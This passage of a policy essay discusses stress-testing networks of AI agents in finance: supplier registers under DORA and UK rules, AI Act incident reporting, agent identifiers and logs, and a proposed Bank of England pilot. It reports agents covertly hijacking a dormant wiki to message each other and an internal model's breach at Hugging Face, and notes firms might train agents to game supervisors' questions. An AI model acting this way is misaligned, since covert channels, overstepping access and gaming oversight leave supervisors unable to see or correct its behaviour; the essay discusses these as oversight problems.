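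The largest obstacle to running such tests on AI agents is probably the lack of shared definitions. Banks measure exposures in money, so a supervisor can add up reports from hundreds of them. If a supervisor asked two firms how many agents they run, one might count every copy of a program and the other every type of job.

Legal powers matter less for a first test, which could rely on volunteers, as the Bank of England's exercise on private markets does. AI developers may be willing to take part. Marc Andries, who directs the EU's oversight of critical technology suppliers, indicated in December 2026 that AI companies had expressed interest in joining that regime (Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026)).

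The tools for acting on a test result are weaker for AI agents than for banks. A supervisor can order a bank to hold more capital, but no equivalent order exists for an agent. Switching agents off is risky because firms come to depend on them. Danielsson (2025) warns in *AI and financial stability* that a shutdown might cause more disruption. The most practical remedy is probably to require a tested fallback for important functions.

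### Registers of technology suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires every financial firm to keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. These registers resemble part of an exposure matrix. According to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Final report on draft ITS on Register of Information* (2024), firms have to add details of subcontractors only for services that support critical or important functions. For those services, firms use a template in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024) to link and rank the suppliers in each chain.

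Suppose a bank buys a payment-screening service from a software company, which runs it on a developer's language model. The register would normally list the developer as a subcontractor. The bank also buys a news-summarising tool from another company that uses the same model. If the bank classes this tool as unimportant, its register need not list the developer in the tool's entry, although a false summary could still mislead the bank's traders.

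Supervisors can see the registers, but the public can see only the list of suppliers that the authorities consider critical. To draw up that list, the three European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets examined each supplier's importance to the system, its role in critical functions and how easily firms could replace it (ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025)). They named 19 in November 2025. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) groups them into cloud companies, data centres, network providers and specialists in financial technology.

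Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the list. Officials said in December 2026 that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but they gave no timetable. Business Quarter reported that designation would let a lead overseer demand information from a developer, inspect it and issue recommendations, with fines in some circumstances. It is uncertain how much control this gives in practice. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' hold over cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

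The British regime for critical third parties is similar but starts from individual suppliers. The Treasury designated Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in July 2026 and added five more in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer, although Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended using the regime for AI and cloud providers (Financial Institutions News, 2026, *Government announces first critical third party designations*).

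Suppliers under the British regime must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. Oversight covers only the resilience of the services they provide to British financial firms (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). Google and Microsoft also sell access to AI models, and how far the regime applies to those models depends on whether the regulators count them among the critical services.

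Both regimes help identify common exposures but are nearly useless for tracing contagion between agents. A contract does not show which version of a model an agent runs, what the agent may do without approval or which other agents it contacts. If two banks' agents trade with each other but neither bank supplies technology to the other, the registers contain no link between the banks.

### Reports of incidents

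The EU's AI Act covers AI developers directly. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". A code of practice that OpenAI has signed gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach, and fifteen if a model has seriously harmed health, rights, property or the environment. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*).

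The incident in that article's title is an example of a link that would not appear in any contract. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September 2026.

OpenAI later sent the Commission a report, but the Commission would not say when. It is unclear whether either deadline applied, because nobody had demonstrated measurable harm. The reporting duty also begins only when a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for a separate breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was an internal one it had never released.

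Testers can use incident reports to choose what kinds of failure to simulate, but even complete reports would reveal few of the links along which the next failure would spread. They would resemble a list of loans that have already gone bad. A bank supervisor could not build an exposure matrix from such a list alone, because most of the dangerous loans are still being repaid on time.

The Commission can demand information from AI developers before an incident occurs. It has used its new powers to demand information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It might also be able to ask how developers test updates and which large customers a faulty update would affect.

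### Identifying agents and logging what they do

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed more direct records in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). An agent identifier would show others that they are dealing with an AI agent, and which one. It could also link to information about the agent's developer and user. An activity log would record what the agent receives and does, so investigators could reconstruct an incident.

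An analyst could combine these records to fill in the links in the network. If one firm's log shows a message sent to a particular agent at 10:02, and the other firm's log shows that the agent received it, the analyst has found one link. Without common identifiers, the analyst would have to match names by hand, as the ECB's staff did with banks' reports of large exposures.

Logs record which agents contact each other, but contact doesn't establish reliance. An agent may receive a thousand messages from another and ignore them all. To turn contacts into something like exposures, testers would still have to measure how often each agent accepts false information.

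The firm that runs an agent, or its supplier, would normally hold the log. An authority could request all of it after an incident and only totals at other times, such as the number of messages between each pair of firms. Totals would keep customers' conversations private, though they can still reveal who does business with whom.

Agents without identifiers would be missing from the data. Some firms run downloaded models on their own computers, so no provider can report what those agents do. Raw data on hidden channels, by contrast, may exist without anyone examining it. A full log of OpenAI's agents would have included the posts on the wiki, but someone would still have had to notice that other agents were reading them.

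### Danielsson and Uthemann's proposal

A supervisor could also use its own AI system to question firms' AI systems directly. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) propose this in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* because they expect AI to make crises faster and more severe.

Their argument starts with a model in which traders decide whether to stay in a market or run, meaning sell and get out. Staying costs *c* and pays *b* if the market survives. The market collapses if the share of traders who get out reaches its strength. A human who tries to get out succeeds with probability *p*, while an AI trader always succeeds. If the share of AI traders is *μ*, the market collapses whenever its strength is below

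threshold = (*c* / *b*) × [(1 − *μ*) × *p* + *μ*]

Suppose *c*/*b* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.6. The threshold is 0.30 when all traders are human, 0.40 when half are AI and 0.50 when all are AI. A market that can withstand the exit of up to 35% of its traders is safe in the first case and collapses in the other two. Waiting becomes more dangerous because each trader knows the others can escape more easily.

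Danielsson and Uthemann add that better information makes traders more likely to all stay or all run, because they agree about the market's strength. Shared data and similar models make it easier for AI traders to run together. But AI can also calm a market by buying after a small shock that would have frightened human traders.

The equation supports the claim that markets with AI traders are more fragile, if AI traders really are better at getting out. The model doesn't include how long events take, so the prediction that a crisis could take minutes or hours instead of days or weeks is plausible but rests on a separate argument.

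Under the proposal, the authority's AI system would query firms' systems about how they would react to a shock or a rescue measure. It would add up the answers, send the combined effect back to the firms' systems and query them again. This process would resemble the Bank of England's exercise with market participants, but it would have more rounds and require much less work from firms. Danielsson and Uthemann also want firms to register the AI systems they use in critical functions. Central banks would set up emergency lending that starts automatically, so that AI traders can account in advance for a limit on how far prices can fall.

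The best argument for asking firms' AI systems directly is that historical data cannot replace their answers. In their earlier paper, Danielsson and Uthemann cite a database in which a typical developed country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43, and each crisis differs in its details. An authority's AI system trained on past crises would therefore have little information about the next one. The authority can at least ask the systems that will make the decisions what they would do.

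Trading firms have reason to object, because each answer reveals part of a strategy. Danielsson suggests that these links might not require firms to share data, and argues that making firms open up their models would leave them less competitive and easier to attack. But anyone who broke into the authority's system could ask the same questions. Publishing only totals protects firms if enough of them take part. If only two did, each could subtract its own answer from the total to learn the other's.

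Firms could also train their agents to give reassuring answers to anything that looks like a supervisor's question. Danielsson and Uthemann cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once authorities use it for control. Unannounced questions would make the test harder to game, as would comparing the answers with logs of real decisions.

If an authority asks in a tense week how agents would react to a ban on fund withdrawals, the agents may conclude that a ban is coming and sell. Managing a crisis is one of the uses Danielsson has in mind for the links, but this risk makes them safer for testing in quiet times.

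Danielsson and Uthemann suggest protecting private data through federated learning, in which each firm trains a common model on its own customers' records and shares only the resulting parameters. Attackers can sometimes recover training data from those parameters, however. A jointly trained model could also add to the herding that Danielsson and Uthemann warn about, because it would give firms one more thing in common. An authority that bought its AI system from the same few suppliers as the banks might share their blind spots too.

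These objections apply less to asking agents what they would do than to the permanent links. A firm could run a scenario on a copy of its own agent and send the supervisor only the decisions.

### A minimal pilot

The Bank of England is best placed to run a first test. It has run an exercise in which firms revised their answers, helps oversee the critical suppliers and is taking part in Project Logos. The EU has better data, but it is split between the financial authorities, which hold the registers, and the AI Office, which receives developers' incident reports. A memorandum signed in January 2026 lets British and EU financial regulators cooperate on critical suppliers. Outside finance, no authority has a relationship with the hospitals, shops and software companies that run agents comparable to the Bank's with financial firms, so a pilot there would have to rely on volunteers.

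A small pilot could involve three large providers of AI agents and about 15 financial firms that use them. It would have five steps:

1. Each firm lists the important functions that agents perform. For each function, it names the model and version, the supplier, the cloud company, the fallback and any outside agents involved. Providers describe the same links from their side, and staff at the Bank compare the two accounts.
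2. The Bank sends out a scenario in which a faulty update forces one provider to withdraw its most widely used model for two days of heavy trading.
3. Firms say what they would do, and the other providers say how much extra work they could take on.
4. The Bank adds up the plans, tells everyone where they conflict and asks for revised answers.
5. The Bank publishes a summary without firms' names or a pass mark.

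This invented example has four firms. The figures are tasks per hour, and the provider of the substitute model can take on 500 more.

| Firm | Tasks on the withdrawn model | Moved to the substitute, first answer | Moved to the substitute, revised answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | 400 | 400 | 150 |
| Small bank | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Fund manager | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| Insurer (staff take over) | 100 | 0 | 0 |
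| **Total** | **1,000** | **900** | **500** |

Each firm's fallback is workable on its own, but together the firms want almost twice what the substitute's provider can supply. In the revised answers, the large bank and the fund manager stop 400 tasks an hour, and the Bank can ask whether any of those tasks matter to other firms.

An outage is the easiest scenario to test first, but a later pilot could keep the bad update running. The provider would supply a deliberately flawed version of its model, firms would run copies of their agents on it, and staff would record how long each firm took to notice. This would reveal more about shared blind spots, but it would cost more, and the copies would have to be carefully isolated from real customers.

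The organisers should decide in advance what would count as a useful result. Useful results would include finding a supplier that several firms unknowingly depend on, or a conflict like the one in the example. It would be even better if the results led some firms to change a contract or a fallback within a few months. An estimate of the total damage in pounds would be less valuable, since central banks' models have been better for finding gaps in data than for measuring losses.

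When a widely used model next fails, the Bank could check whether firms did what they had said they would do. Supervisors already collect cases for comparison. Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, describes the first annual report on technology incidents under DORA. If the pilot found nothing new to the firms, and no firm changed its plans, there would be little reason to repeat it.

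### How the pilot could mislead

The best argument against the pilot is that an incomplete map can make people very confident in a wrong answer. Suppose each error in a network of agents causes 1.2 more at the next step, on average, so errors multiply. If firms report only 80% of the links, spread evenly across the network, the calculated figure is 0.96, which implies that errors will die out.

The missing links would probably also be riskier than average, because a firm that knows which agents it runs and reports them all is likely to manage them well. The gaps would include chatbots that employees use without permission, downloaded models, and customers' agents, which might move deposits out of a bank. If reporting became burdensome, firms would also have a reason to class more functions as unimportant.

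A reassuring summary could then increase the risk. Firms might give their agents more freedom, or they might all choose the substitute model that did well in the test, which would create a new common exposure. The IMF's stress tests were falsely reassuring about Iceland in 2008, even though the IMF had far better data on banks than anyone has on AI agents.

A simpler rule might also achieve most of the benefit. Regulators could require each important function to keep running for two days without its main model, which would need no map or network calculation. But all four firms in the example might pass that test separately and still overload the substitute together. The pilot is worth its cost only if such collective problems are common, and nobody knows yet whether they are.

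These objections are very strong against any overall rating or all-clear, but weaker against a list of specific problems, because a shared supplier found in the pilot is a real dependency even if the map omits ten others. The published summary should therefore list the problems found and the kinds of agent left out, and include no verdict on whether the system is safe.
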